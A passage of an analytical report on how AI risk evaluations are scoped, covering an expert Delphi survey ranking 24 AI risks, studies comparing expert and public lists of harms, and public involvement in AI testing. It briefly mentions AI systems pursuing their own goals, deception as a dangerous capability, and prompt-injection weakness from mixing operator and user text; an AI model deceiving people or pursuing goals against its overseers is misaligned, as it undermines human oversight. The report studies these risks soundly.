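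A more direct test would take a large random sample of projects, compare the topics each agency drafted before the comment period with those it adopted afterwards, and check whether the added topics affected the final decision. The comparison is possible for Berger's inquiry, because his rulings record what each side asked for and what he included. Even there, it is harder to tell whether the added topics affected the decision, because the National Energy Board reached similar conclusions by another route.

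### From pipelines to software

Berger could list the communities along the pipeline's route and visit every one. The people affected by a general-purpose chatbot are scattered across many countries, and some do not know that it has affected them. The people affected by software built for a specific purpose are easier to identify. Amsterdam knew who applied for welfare, and an employer knows who applies for its jobs, so either could notify those people before choosing what to test.

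Software also changes faster than a pipeline. A developer may replace a model several times in the time it takes to prepare an impact statement, and a scope that was sensible for a text chatbot may miss the main dangers once the same product can spend money or send emails. Berger had a smaller version of this problem because the companies kept changing their designs. He warned that if Arctic Gas had to move construction from winter to summer, the project would need a complete reassessment. For software, a new group of users or a new power to act without approval could trigger a similar reassessment, while smaller updates could be tested under the existing scope.

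The legal difference is harder to overcome. A railway needs federal approval, and that requirement gives the public notice, a chance to comment and somebody to sue. HireVue and Meta needed no such approval for their private contracts, so nobody outside had a right to see a draft scope or to sue over what it left out. A company could voluntarily promise these rights, but it could also withdraw them when the comments became inconvenient.

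A contract could nevertheless include much of Berger's procedure. A client could publish a draft scope before the testing starts, have the evaluator give written reasons for rejecting a proposed topic, pay outside groups to prepare their comments, and let them see the client's earlier test results. Confidentiality would limit access to those results, but it need not affect the other steps. The payments would be a small part of the cost of developing a major model.

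An AI developer can argue that an app another firm builds on its model is a separate project, much as the Board treated the oil wells. Sotomayor's question, whether the Board had the power to act on the harm, is useful here too. The Board could not refuse a railway because of the oil, but a developer can usually restrict how customers use its model or cut off their access. It therefore has a much weaker excuse for leaving customers' uses out of its tests.

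## A panel of 272 experts ranks AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do by 2030, who would suffer from it and who ought to prevent it. The survey covered only experts, whereas Berger also listened to villagers before he made his recommendations. The paper's core team came from the University of Queensland and the MIT FutureTech research group.

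Researchers use expert elicitation, which means asking experts for their judgement, when there is too little data to calculate a risk directly. Nobody has a record of past pandemics caused by AI-designed viruses, for example. Testers could use the panel's ranking to decide what to examine first. The team plans to check whether AI developers and other large companies are responding in proportion to the experts' concern, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

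### How a Delphi study works

The team used the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Participants first answer the same questions alone. The organisers then show everybody, without names, how the group answered and what reasons people gave, and each participant can revise their answers. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing much. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, one a month from September to November 2025.

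In an ordinary meeting, junior people may defer to a famous professor, and whoever talks most can sway the group. Anonymity removes most of that pressure. The feedback also helps people who have misread a definition, because they may notice the mistake from others' comments and correct their rating.

The method can't correct for something that everyone on the panel overlooks. If nobody on a panel has lived on welfare, nobody may think of what a delayed payment does to a family. That harm then won't appear in the first round's answers or in the feedback, and later rounds will only make participants more confident in an incomplete picture. Some pressure to conform also remains, since participants can see from the feedback when they are in a minority.

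The paper reprints comments from people who changed their minds between rounds and people who refused to, but it does not report how far the average ratings moved. One participant moved the education sector from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems after reading what others had written. Another continued to rate regulators "minimally responsible" for addressing AI fraud, arguing that nobody holds judges responsible for crime. The researchers chose which comments to reprint, so the comments don't show how common either reaction was.

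Unchanged ratings are also hard to interpret, because the survey software filled in people's earlier ratings to save them time. Someone who left a rating unchanged may have reconsidered it or just clicked past the question. Only 214 of the 272 participants (79%) completed all three rounds. If people who disagreed with the majority were more likely to drop out, the group's answers would have moved closer together even if nobody changed their mind.

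### Who counted as an expert

Saeri and colleagues defined experts as people with "substantial knowledge, professional experience, or research contributions" related to harms from AI. To qualify, a person needed either at least two years in a relevant job (for instance at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency) or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. All but three of the 272 had the job experience, and 228 met both conditions.

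The MIT AI Risk Repository team invited 826 people from its database and on colleagues' recommendations to take the survey for *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and 163 of them completed it. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. The participants included AI risk specialists at banks and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

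Anke van der Vliet had spent decades representing welfare recipients in Amsterdam and knew a good deal about what happens to people when a benefits office suspects them. She probably would not have qualified for the panel, because she had not worked in AI governance.

The panel included participants from 37 countries, but of the 211 whose region the paper lists, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and two from Africa. About 68% of the panel were men. Nine participants worked for companies building the most capable models.

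The researchers admit that the panel does not perfectly represent AI experts, and add that other surveys in the field have been up to 90% male. They suggest that future studies could give more weight to under-represented groups. This would work better for women, who made up about a quarter of the panel, than for the two Africans. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population, so weighting by population would give each of them almost a tenth of the total vote. Weighting also can't add knowledge that nobody on the panel has.

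The researchers also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Recruiting equally qualified people in a different way might have produced lower estimates.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the paper's 188 authors list the bank as their affiliation. The researchers say the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Their statement does not mention the design, which determines a study's scope, but there is no sign that the bank changed anything.

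### From 100 points to a score

For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments added no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they made cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

The full scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy, the environment and discrimination. Three of them give a good idea of how it works:

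| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
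| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that applied.

The researchers then multiplied each level by its probability and added up the results. In the example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic:

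0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55.

Another expert could give 61% to negligible harm and 39% to catastrophic harm. The score would be almost the same, at 2.56, even though this expert thinks a catastrophe is nearly eight times as likely. The probability of catastrophe is therefore worth reading alongside the score.

### The ranking

These five risks had the highest average scores under business as usual:

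| Risk | Average score (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations | Experts in this field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
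| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own actions. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

The order within the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. Power centralisation would move above competitive dynamics if the risks were ranked by the chance of catastrophe.

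On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The experts may have had very different policies in mind, since the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence. Adding these percentages together would not give the overall chance of catastrophe, because one catastrophe could count under several risks.

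The researchers also asked everyone on the panel to pick the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of the panel picked it. If people had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have picked each one. Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five, and overreliance on AI, which was 20th by severity, came eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may have come to mind more easily, or that people worry about things the severity scale doesn't capture. A tester who wanted to cover the panel's "top five" AI risks would get a different list depending on which question they used.

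### One disaster or many small losses

Some of the experts counted the combined harm from many incidents as a catastrophe, whereas a reader who hears of a 21% chance of catastrophe will probably imagine a single terrible event. One comment on fraud reads that AI scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The scale has no such threshold, but $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, so this participant had apparently added up all the world's AI scams over that period. Comments on cyberattacks and false information used the same figure.

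This is a reasonable reading of the question, which was how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years. But it means that many ordinary thefts, taken together, can count as catastrophic, as can a pandemic that kills a million people. Another participant calculated that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries losing a year's pay would also qualify, even if society as a whole was doing well.

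Participants also differed on what to compare the harm with. One asked whether the researchers wanted the total harm from AI systems or the difference from a world without AI. The two figures may differ greatly if, for example, a biased medical formula replaces a test that many patients could never have afforded.

The finding about 18 of the 24 risks is therefore less alarming than it sounds, at least for risks whose costs accumulate. MIT Sloan quotes Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, as saying that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks at this level intolerable. That comparison works for a disaster that kills a million people, but it is much weaker for total costs of $100 billion, which many familiar technologies cause through accidents and crime.

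### How an average can hide two camps

Suppose ten experts rate the same risk. Two of them think a catastrophe is 92% likely and the other eight say 2%. The average is

(2 × 92 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 20%,

although nobody believes that the chance is anywhere near 20%. Ten experts who all said 20% would produce the same average. In the second case a tester could simply use the figure. In the first, it would be more useful to find out what the two know or assume that the eight don't.

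The intervals in the table describe the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of individual answers, so they don't show which case applies. They do allow a rough estimate of the spread. With around 100 people rating dangerous capabilities, an interval from 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is larger than the average of 21.5%. Since nobody can answer less than 0%, the answers must have been lopsided, probably with many people well below the average and a smaller number far above it. This rules out a panel that broadly agreed on one in five, but it doesn't prove that there were two separate camps.

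Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals. On that risk, one participant expected that by 2030 models would be able to complete a week or two of an engineer's work unaided, and thought a catastrophe "quite likely". Another doubted that any AI system could yet form its own goals. A third expected many narrow systems to cause many smaller kinds of damage.

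The researchers sensibly did not claim a consensus on severity. They did apply a consensus rule to their questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, which used a scale from 1 to 5. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.)

The panel reached consensus on 81% of the cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable" (5), but only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable" (3). Part of this difference is arithmetic. A median of 5 requires more than half of the experts to answer 5, so those cases already meet the second requirement or come close. A median of 3 can occur even when very few experts answered 3.

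### Where the list of 24 risks came from

The panel's list of risk domains came from the taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose makers had collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories. Peter Slattery, who led that work, is also on the core team of the Delphi study. The team considered official alternatives, including the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act, but found them too narrow, too closely tied to particular regulations, or divided at the wrong level of detail.

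Some Delphi studies begin with an open question and build the list from the answers. Saeri and colleagues describe no stage at which the experts could add a risk. Some participants objected in the comment boxes, but the categories stayed the same. Keeping the list fixed can be defended on practical grounds, because the survey was already long and risks added in the second round would have received one less round of feedback. A list drawn from 74 frameworks is also less likely to have an obvious gap than one a single team invented. But if most of the frameworks' writers had overlooked a harm, the panel had no formal way to add it.

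The ranking also depends on where the categories are divided. The researchers concede that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Merging these two categories would have brought another risk into the top five, while separating weapons from cyberattacks might have dropped one of them from it.

Some of the 24 risks are better described as causes of harm than as harms. Participants said this about weak regulation, opaque models and interactions between AI systems, and it is also true of competitive dynamics. This makes the ranking hard to turn into tests. An evaluator can ask a chatbot for bomb-making instructions, as AILuminate's makers did, or check its answers for falsehoods, but no set of prompts will measure a race between companies or the concentration of wealth. Those risks need other kinds of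 study, and a developer could pass every available model test without anyone having examined them.

A broad category can also hide a vulnerable group. Almost all the experts agreed that the sector "Accommodation, Food, and Other Services" was at low risk. The sector includes hotels and restaurants, but also civic, social and religious organisations, which most of the experts probably didn't have in mind when they rated it. One participant pointed out that a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross had exposed the data of more than 515,000 people, including missing persons and families separated by war.

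The list included the risk to AI systems' own welfare, but the severity scale had no column for harm to an AI system. The researchers told participants to adapt the human rights column, and many struggled to do so. The researchers left the results out of the main figures and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgment that the issue is unimportant.

### Small groups of raters

Because experts rated only their own fields, the number of raters varied from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. In a group of 34, one answer can noticeably change the average. The experts who rated environmental harm put the chance of catastrophe with mitigations at 12% on average. If one of them had answered 90%, removing that answer would lower the average to 9.6%, and environmental harm would no longer be among the five risks above 10%. In a group of 163, removing the same answer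 would lower a 12% average only to 11.5%.

Asking specialists still makes sense, because a researcher who studies data centres' water use knows more about it than one who studies deepfakes. But people often choose a field because they think it is important, so each group of specialists may overrate its own subject. Some groups may do this more than others, which makes it risky to compare scores between groups.

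### What expertise can settle

Experts are most useful when they explain how something could go wrong. One participant wrote that AI systems process an administrator's instructions and a user's text in the same way, so protection has to come from external safeguards, which will sometimes fail. Few members of the public would know this, and it gives testers a specific weakness to probe.

An expert can know how a disaster could happen without knowing how likely it is. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They chose specialists anyway because generalists may lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a fair reason to trust the panel's ranking of the risks more than its percentages. They also say that the panel's estimates match those of forecasting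 platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is a loose standard, since an estimate of 2% would match one of 20%.

The severity scale requires a third kind of judgement, about how bad one harm is compared with another. A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion both count as catastrophic. That equates to $100,000 per life, far less than rich countries are usually willing to spend to prevent a death. Election interference counts as "minor", on the same level as a loss of $10,000. The researchers took the scale from earlier frameworks, tested it on six experts, and acknowledge that its levels may not be equivalent. Technical knowledge could not make them equivalent, so lay people, including those who draw up their own lists of harms, have as much right to an opinion on this as computer scientists.

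Most of the panel thought that developers of general-purpose AI and governments should bear most of the responsibility for AI risks. One participant disagreed, arguing that knife makers would sell only blunt knives if the law punished them for stabbings. Saeri and colleagues say that better evidence could in principle settle disagreements about who is exposed to a risk, but that disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values.

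The panel also rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. The researchers did not recruit anyone to represent those groups, although some participants may have belonged to them. The researchers propose another Delphi study to agree on a better severity scale. If they again invite only AI specialists, those specialists will decide how to weigh financial losses, deaths and election interference against one another.

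## Harms named by experts and harms named by the public

The 272 experts ranked AI risks without a list of risks from the people they considered most vulnerable. People have long asked whether experts and those most at risk would list different harms, and the same question applies to AI.

The American journalist Walter Lippmann would have doubted that it was worth asking them. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that modern life is too complicated for ordinary citizens to follow, because each of them sees a small part of it and knows the rest from newspapers and stereotypes. He wanted trained specialists to establish the facts for officials, with the public stepping in occasionally to back one side or the other. The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of the diagnosis but not the remedy. "The man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches," he wrote in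 *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Experts who lose touch with the wearers will mend the wrong thing. (Later writers made the two men into fiercer opponents than they were.)

Researchers can test both views. If Dewey was right, people outside the field should be good at naming harms they would feel themselves and worse at naming harms that happen out of sight, such as the electricity a data centre uses. If Lippmann was right, the public's list should consist mostly of harms that newspapers have already reported.

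### What 295 Americans worried about

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questions, and aimed for equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups.

Participants read about "Tech-X", a thinly disguised version of the chatbots and image generators of the time, and about a much more capable successor five to ten years away. They listed tasks for both and picked the one AI would change most. They then described what would happen if somebody misused the technology for that task, and what would happen if it worked badly. Finally, they described the good and bad consequences of nobody ever building it, and decided whether it should exist. Half finished within about 25 minutes.

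Three of the researchers read roughly a quarter of the answers and drew up categories from what they found. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, sorted the rest. These are some of the harms, with the share of participants who mentioned each:

| Harm | If people misuse the technology | If it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Financial trouble | 16.3% | 20.7% |
| Physical harm | 12.9% | 23.7% |
| Manipulation | 12.9% | 1.0% |
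| Misinformation | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Mental harm | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Distrust of institutions | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Human extinction | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Environmental harm | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Mun and colleagues compared the answers with an expert review of generative AI's social effects by Irene Solaiman and colleagues. Some themes overlapped, but the participants added, or described in more detail, a loss of trust in AI, a loss of trust in institutions such as the medical profession, and stalled progress. The experts said more about environmental harm and the labour that goes into AI's data.

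This fits Dewey's remark that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches fairly well. A patient who stops trusting doctors after a bad AI diagnosis knows about it, while few chatbot users meet the people who labelled the training data. But Mun and colleagues compare the two lists only in a short passage, and they did not count how many harms appeared on both.

The experts and the public also had very different assignments. Solaiman and colleagues set out to review AI's effects on society as a whole, while each participant had less than half an hour to think about one task, which 83% wanted somebody to build. A person who picked help with the grocery shopping had little reason to bring up data centres. But when asked what good would come of never building the technology, one participant wrote that "AI requires a lot of energy". Some of the difference between the lists may therefore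 come from the questions. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same question and the same time, then have coders sort the answers without knowing who wrote them.

It also matters which members of the public take part. Nearly 59% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and all of them were comfortable enough online to find paid surveys. *Who should I involve in my research and why?*, an article about health research, warns that patients and carers cannot stand in for the public. The public cannot stand in for people with direct experience either. A few hundred survey-takers can describe what Americans worry about, but few of them will know what it is like to have a benefits office go through their bank records.

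The survey's most useful result for test designers is that the harm people expected from *not* building an application, which most tests don't cover, predicted their verdict on it better than the harm they expected from building it. The standardised coefficient was 0.27 for the harm of not building it, compared with −0.08 for harm through misuse and −0.12 for harm through poor performance, neither clearly different from zero. The benefits of not building it were the second-strongest predictor, at −0.20. One participant rejected an AI grocery shopper because people would otherwise have to "go outside and interact in society". Participants who already liked AI may have rated everything in its favour, so the correlation doesn't show how they made up their minds. But a list of what a system might do wrong leaves out what people would do without it, which Amsterdam's welfare advocates also wanted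 to discuss.

### Stories and the spread of harms

In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how they asked people to list harms and kept the kind of participant roughly constant. They recruited 45 people, most of them studying or working in computing, and put 15 in each of three groups. The study is therefore a poor test of how experts and the public differ, but it helps show how much a list of harms depends on the way people are asked for it.

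Everyone attended a short tutorial and then wrote at least two good and two bad outcomes for a health product, such as an app that infers stress from a video of someone's face. The control group started writing right after the tutorial. The second group first read two AI-generated stories, one where the product helped and one where it did harm. The third group discussed such stories with chatbots that played a moderator and experts, such as a nurse or an engineer.

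Two coders sorted the bad outcomes into 17 types of harm from a taxonomy by Renee Shelby and colleagues. Three types made up 79% of the harms in the control group and 43% in the discussion group: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy.

Zhao and colleagues measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If pᵢ is the share of harms that belong to type i, the entropy is

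H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

H is measured in bits. If every harm belongs to one type, H is 0. Two equally common types give 1 bit, four give 2 and eight give 3. The value 2 to the power of H is easier to picture than H because it is the number of equally common types that would produce the same spread.

| Group | Harms named | Types used | Entropy (bits) | Equally used types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62 | 7 | 2.329 | about 5 |
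| Read stories | 69 | 10 | 2.927 | about 8 |
| Discussed stories | 68 | 17 | 3.701 | about 13 |

The control group used seven types, but it used three of them so often that its answers were only as varied as if it had used five types equally often.

The paper's significance tests don't help in judging these gaps. They include a t-statistic of 686, which is far too large for groups of 15 and almost certainly comes from counting computer-generated resamples as extra people. A cruder calculation, which treats each person's answers as one answer repeated, puts the control and discussion groups nearly four standard errors apart, so that difference is probably real. The group that read the stories without discussing them was less than two standard errors from the control group, so chance could explain that difference.

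The evidence for the discussion group's seven extra types is also weak. The types are based on 15 harms, and three of the types appeared only once. The coders agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so a different coder might not have found some of these types.

A bigger problem is that the participants may have been repeating the AI's ideas. Zhao and colleagues stress that the people did the ethical reasoning themselves, but the stories depicted harms and the simulated experts discussed them. Participants said the exercise brought up "the lack of cultural context" and "masking of feelings". A simulated session printed in the paper describes a patient as possibly masking emotions and attributes this to culture. If participants took their ideas from this material, the wider list of harms came partly from the language model.

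A broader list is not necessarily more accurate. Somebody who picked types from the taxonomy at random would score close to the maximum of 4.09 bits without thinking about the product. The paper's examples from people who had the stories include a recruitment algorithm biased against women and the use of deepfakes to make explicit videos. Both harms are serious, but a carbohydrate-counting app won't cause either. Zhao and colleagues accept that breadth doesn't measure whether a harm is plausible, but they argue that it is still useful early on, when a team that thinks only of privacy could overlook a problem it might easily have fixed.

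They also ran the exercise on 150 simulated people, each a language model with an invented biography. The groups ranked in the same order, but their entropies were equivalent to only about 4, 5 and 9 equally used types, so the simulated people's answers were less varied than the real participants' in every condition. However, the simulated people mentioned environmental harm three times, and it is not among the real participants' 17 types. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, by three specialists in patient involvement and a member of the public, warns that such personas could reduce or replace patients' own input in research. The narrower range of the simulated answers is a practical reason to share that worry.

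### Picking harms from a list

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, used the same taxonomy but had participants choose harms from it. They gave an hour's lecture on bias and harm to 251 students at two European universities, most of them in technical subjects. Each student then judged two short scenarios in which a biased AI system diagnosed disease or screened job applicants, and chose up to two harms for each. GPT-4 answered the same questions for every scenario. The researchers pooled its answers with the students' and arranged them in an Ethical Matrix like the one ORCAA used for HireVue, with types of bias along the top.

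The students' answers depended on whose position they were considering. For a patient, between 47% and 80% chose damage to health, which was the most common answer, or tied for most common, under all five types of bias. For a job applicant, they mostly chose lost opportunities. For the developer of hiring software that employers used in a setting it wasn't designed for, 56% chose a loss of control.

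An expert could have predicted most of the students' answers. Tantalaki and colleagues treat the agreement with earlier research as a sign that the answers were meaningful, and it is reasonable evidence that the students were paying attention. But if the goal of asking the public is to learn what experts have overlooked, agreement with experts can't show that the exercise worked.

The design made unexpected answers unlikely because students could not add a harm and the researchers had dropped the taxonomy's society-wide harms, including environmental damage. They dropped these because they are hard to trace to particular design decisions. Participants in AI projects typically join after such choices have been made, which *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) also criticizes. Of the studies described here, only Particip-AI built its categories from the participants' own words, so only it could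 have discovered a type of harm missing from an expert's taxonomy.

The statistics are also weak, because each scenario had about 16 responses. For eight combinations of field and stakeholder, the researchers tested whether the choice of harms changed with the type of bias, and they found a clear difference in one. Some students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence.

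ECHO pooled the answers, so it also doesn't show whether GPT-4 named anything that the students missed, or vice versa. Tantalaki and colleagues leave this comparison for later work, although they already have both sets of answers.

### Estimating what both groups missed

If researchers did count the overlap between an expert list and a public one, they could also roughly estimate how many harms neither group had found. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked.

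Suppose a city plans a chatbot for housing advice. (The example is invented.) Experts list 30 harms, residents list 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The residents found 12 of the experts' 30, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the harms there are, their 24 must be 40% of the total:

30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

Together the two groups have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different harms, so about 18 are still missing.

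This works only if finding a harm on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other, and if every harm is about equally easy to notice. Somebody also has to decide which harms on the two lists are the same, and whether they are all real. The estimate is very sensitive to these things:

| Change to the example | Experts | Residents | On both lists | Estimated total | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
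| None | 30 | 24 | 12 | 60 | 42 |
| Both groups read the same news | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| Coders match harms more strictly | 30 | 24 | 9 | 80 | 45 |
| Six of the residents' harms could never happen | 30 | 18 | 12 | 45 | 36 |

When both groups have read about the same scandals, they name the same harms regardless of how thoroughly they searched. In the second row, this overlap makes it seem that only four harms are missing, even though the actual number of harms has not changed. These numbers illustrate Lippmann's worry. A public that knows about AI mainly from the press adds little to an expert list, and its agreement makes the list look more complete than it is.

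Harms that are hard to notice also make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 60 real harms, 30 obvious and 30 obscure, and each group independently spots 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each group then lists 24 + 3 = 27 harms. On average, the lists share 19.2 obvious harms and 0.3 obscure ones, so the estimate is 27 × 27 / 19.5, or about 37. That is more than 20 too low, because almost nobody saw the obscure harms. The estimate can be too high if experts look only for technical faults and residents only for everyday trouble, because their lists will hardly overlap even when each covers nearly all the harms of its kind.

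Even if all the conditions held, 12 shared harms would be too few for a precise estimate. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 42 to 75 total harms for the original example, so anywhere from none to more than 30 could still be missing.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to decide when to stop inspecting a program or its design. Several people look for defects separately, and the overlap between their lists suggests how many remain. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Lionel Briand and colleagues checked such estimates against real inspections. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Experts and residents make only two lists, the fewest the method can use, so a city would do better to split them into several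 small groups that work separately. Engineers can also usually confirm a defect by examining the program, but nobody can confirm a harm that hasn't happened yet.

The overlap between the harms experts name and the harms the public names is more useful as a warning that some harms are missing than as a way to count them. A small overlap suggests that it is worth asking more people, or at least different people, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because the most likely errors would all lead people to stop looking too early.

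### Does public involvement make the science worse?

Megan Price, director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit of statisticians, writes in HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025) that many AI developers think involving affected communities is ethically right but fear that it will degrade the research. Matias and Price (2025) argue in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that people with lived experience can improve the research and should help to design evaluations, collect the data and interpret the results.

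The best evidence against the worry that lay judgements are unreliable comes from Chicago. For years the police department published only its own summaries of complaints against officers, until a court made it release the text. The Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation, recruited hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise complaints. Its data director, trina reynolds-tyler, and HRDAG's Tarak Shah then trained a machine-learning model on the volunteers' labels and used it to sort the rest. The police had often played down what people reported. Some complaints that volunteers read as sexual assault or rape appeared in the official summaries as something routine, such as an improper search.

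The police summaries may well have been consistent with one another and still wrong. Reliability is easy to measure by giving the same complaint to several volunteers and seeing how often they agree. Trained coders in the storytelling study agreed moderately with one another, which suggests that professionals should be tested the same way.

What one community notices is often not true elsewhere, but this matters less for finding a harm than for measuring it. The Chicago volunteers noticed that many people complained about police failing to respond to missing-person reports. They had not shown how common these failures were, but their observation gave reynolds-tyler and the reporter Sarah Conway a reason to investigate, and the investigation won a Pulitzer Prize. Testers could likewise start with a harm noticed by residents of one neighbourhood and treat it as a hypothesis to check on a proper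 sample.

The third objection is that lay people's choices are subjective. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) responds with the example of a hospital that wants to know whether AI is improving patients' health. The hospital might track the cost of their care because it is easy to count, but costs also fall when people stop going to the doctor. Choosing cost as the measure is a subjective judgement too, and patients or nurses may be the first to notice that it is a bad one.

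This is a good reason to think that experts' measures involve judgement, but it doesn't prove that the public is needed to correct them. In a real case, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019) that a widely used program underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted costs instead of illness. These academics found the problem by analysing patients' records.

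Matias and Price also chose their examples to support an argument. Price recalls that they began the project hoping to show that participation strengthens AI research, and several examples come from their own work. Successes like Chicago show that public involvement can improve a study, but not how often it makes no difference or wastes everyone's time.

*Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a systematic review of tools for cancer care, found that few studies had checked whether involving patients affected fairness, transparency or accountability. Most had measured whether people found the tool usable and acceptable. The reviewers saw limited evidence that participation had shaped decisions about safety. Participation may have had little influence, or too few studies may have looked for it.

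*Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on healthcare AI, argues that community members should have real authority over the criteria for an evaluation and over whether to deploy the system, not just a chance to contribute. The Chicago volunteers had no such authority. The case for giving communities this authority depends on whether people who will bear a risk have a right to help decide if it is acceptable, not on whether residents would produce a longer or better list of harms than experts.

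## Samiksha: testing health chatbots on questions from Indian communities

In an Indian project called Samiksha (a word of Sanskrit origin for careful analysis), members of the public wrote the test questions for health chatbots and then rated the answers, whereas the Chicago volunteers sorted complaints that other people had written. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, which ran from June to August 2025. The partners were Microsoft Research India; the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which promotes public involvement in AI; and Karya, which offers paid digital work to people with few other opportunities.

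Two earlier projects had tried parts of this. In STELA, focus groups from under-represented communities in the United States worked out rules for chatbots, but according to *CALMA* (2025), the researchers had chosen the themes and sample dialogues. Rida Qadri and colleagues held workshops with South Asian communities on how AI represents their cultures, and argued for "thick evaluations", in which communities define the measures themselves. Unlike STELA, Samiksha let participants write the test items, but it asked them to rate the answers on a fixed scale.

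### From interview notes to test questions

The researchers interviewed representatives of five civil society organisations that work on health: ARMMAN, Eka Care, iLab, KHPT and Khushi Baby. Four of the five had already deployed a chatbot. The researchers had planned to collect model questions with model answers, but soon switched to looser conversations about what people ask and where chatbots mislead them. They took notes but did not record the interviews.

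They grouped the recurring points in their notes into 15 topics, then merged these into eight themes: access to healthcare, injuries and infections, chronic conditions, wellness, reproductive health, maternal health, children's health, and care of the elderly. They put everything else under a ninth heading. For each theme, they wrote a few example questions in Indian English.

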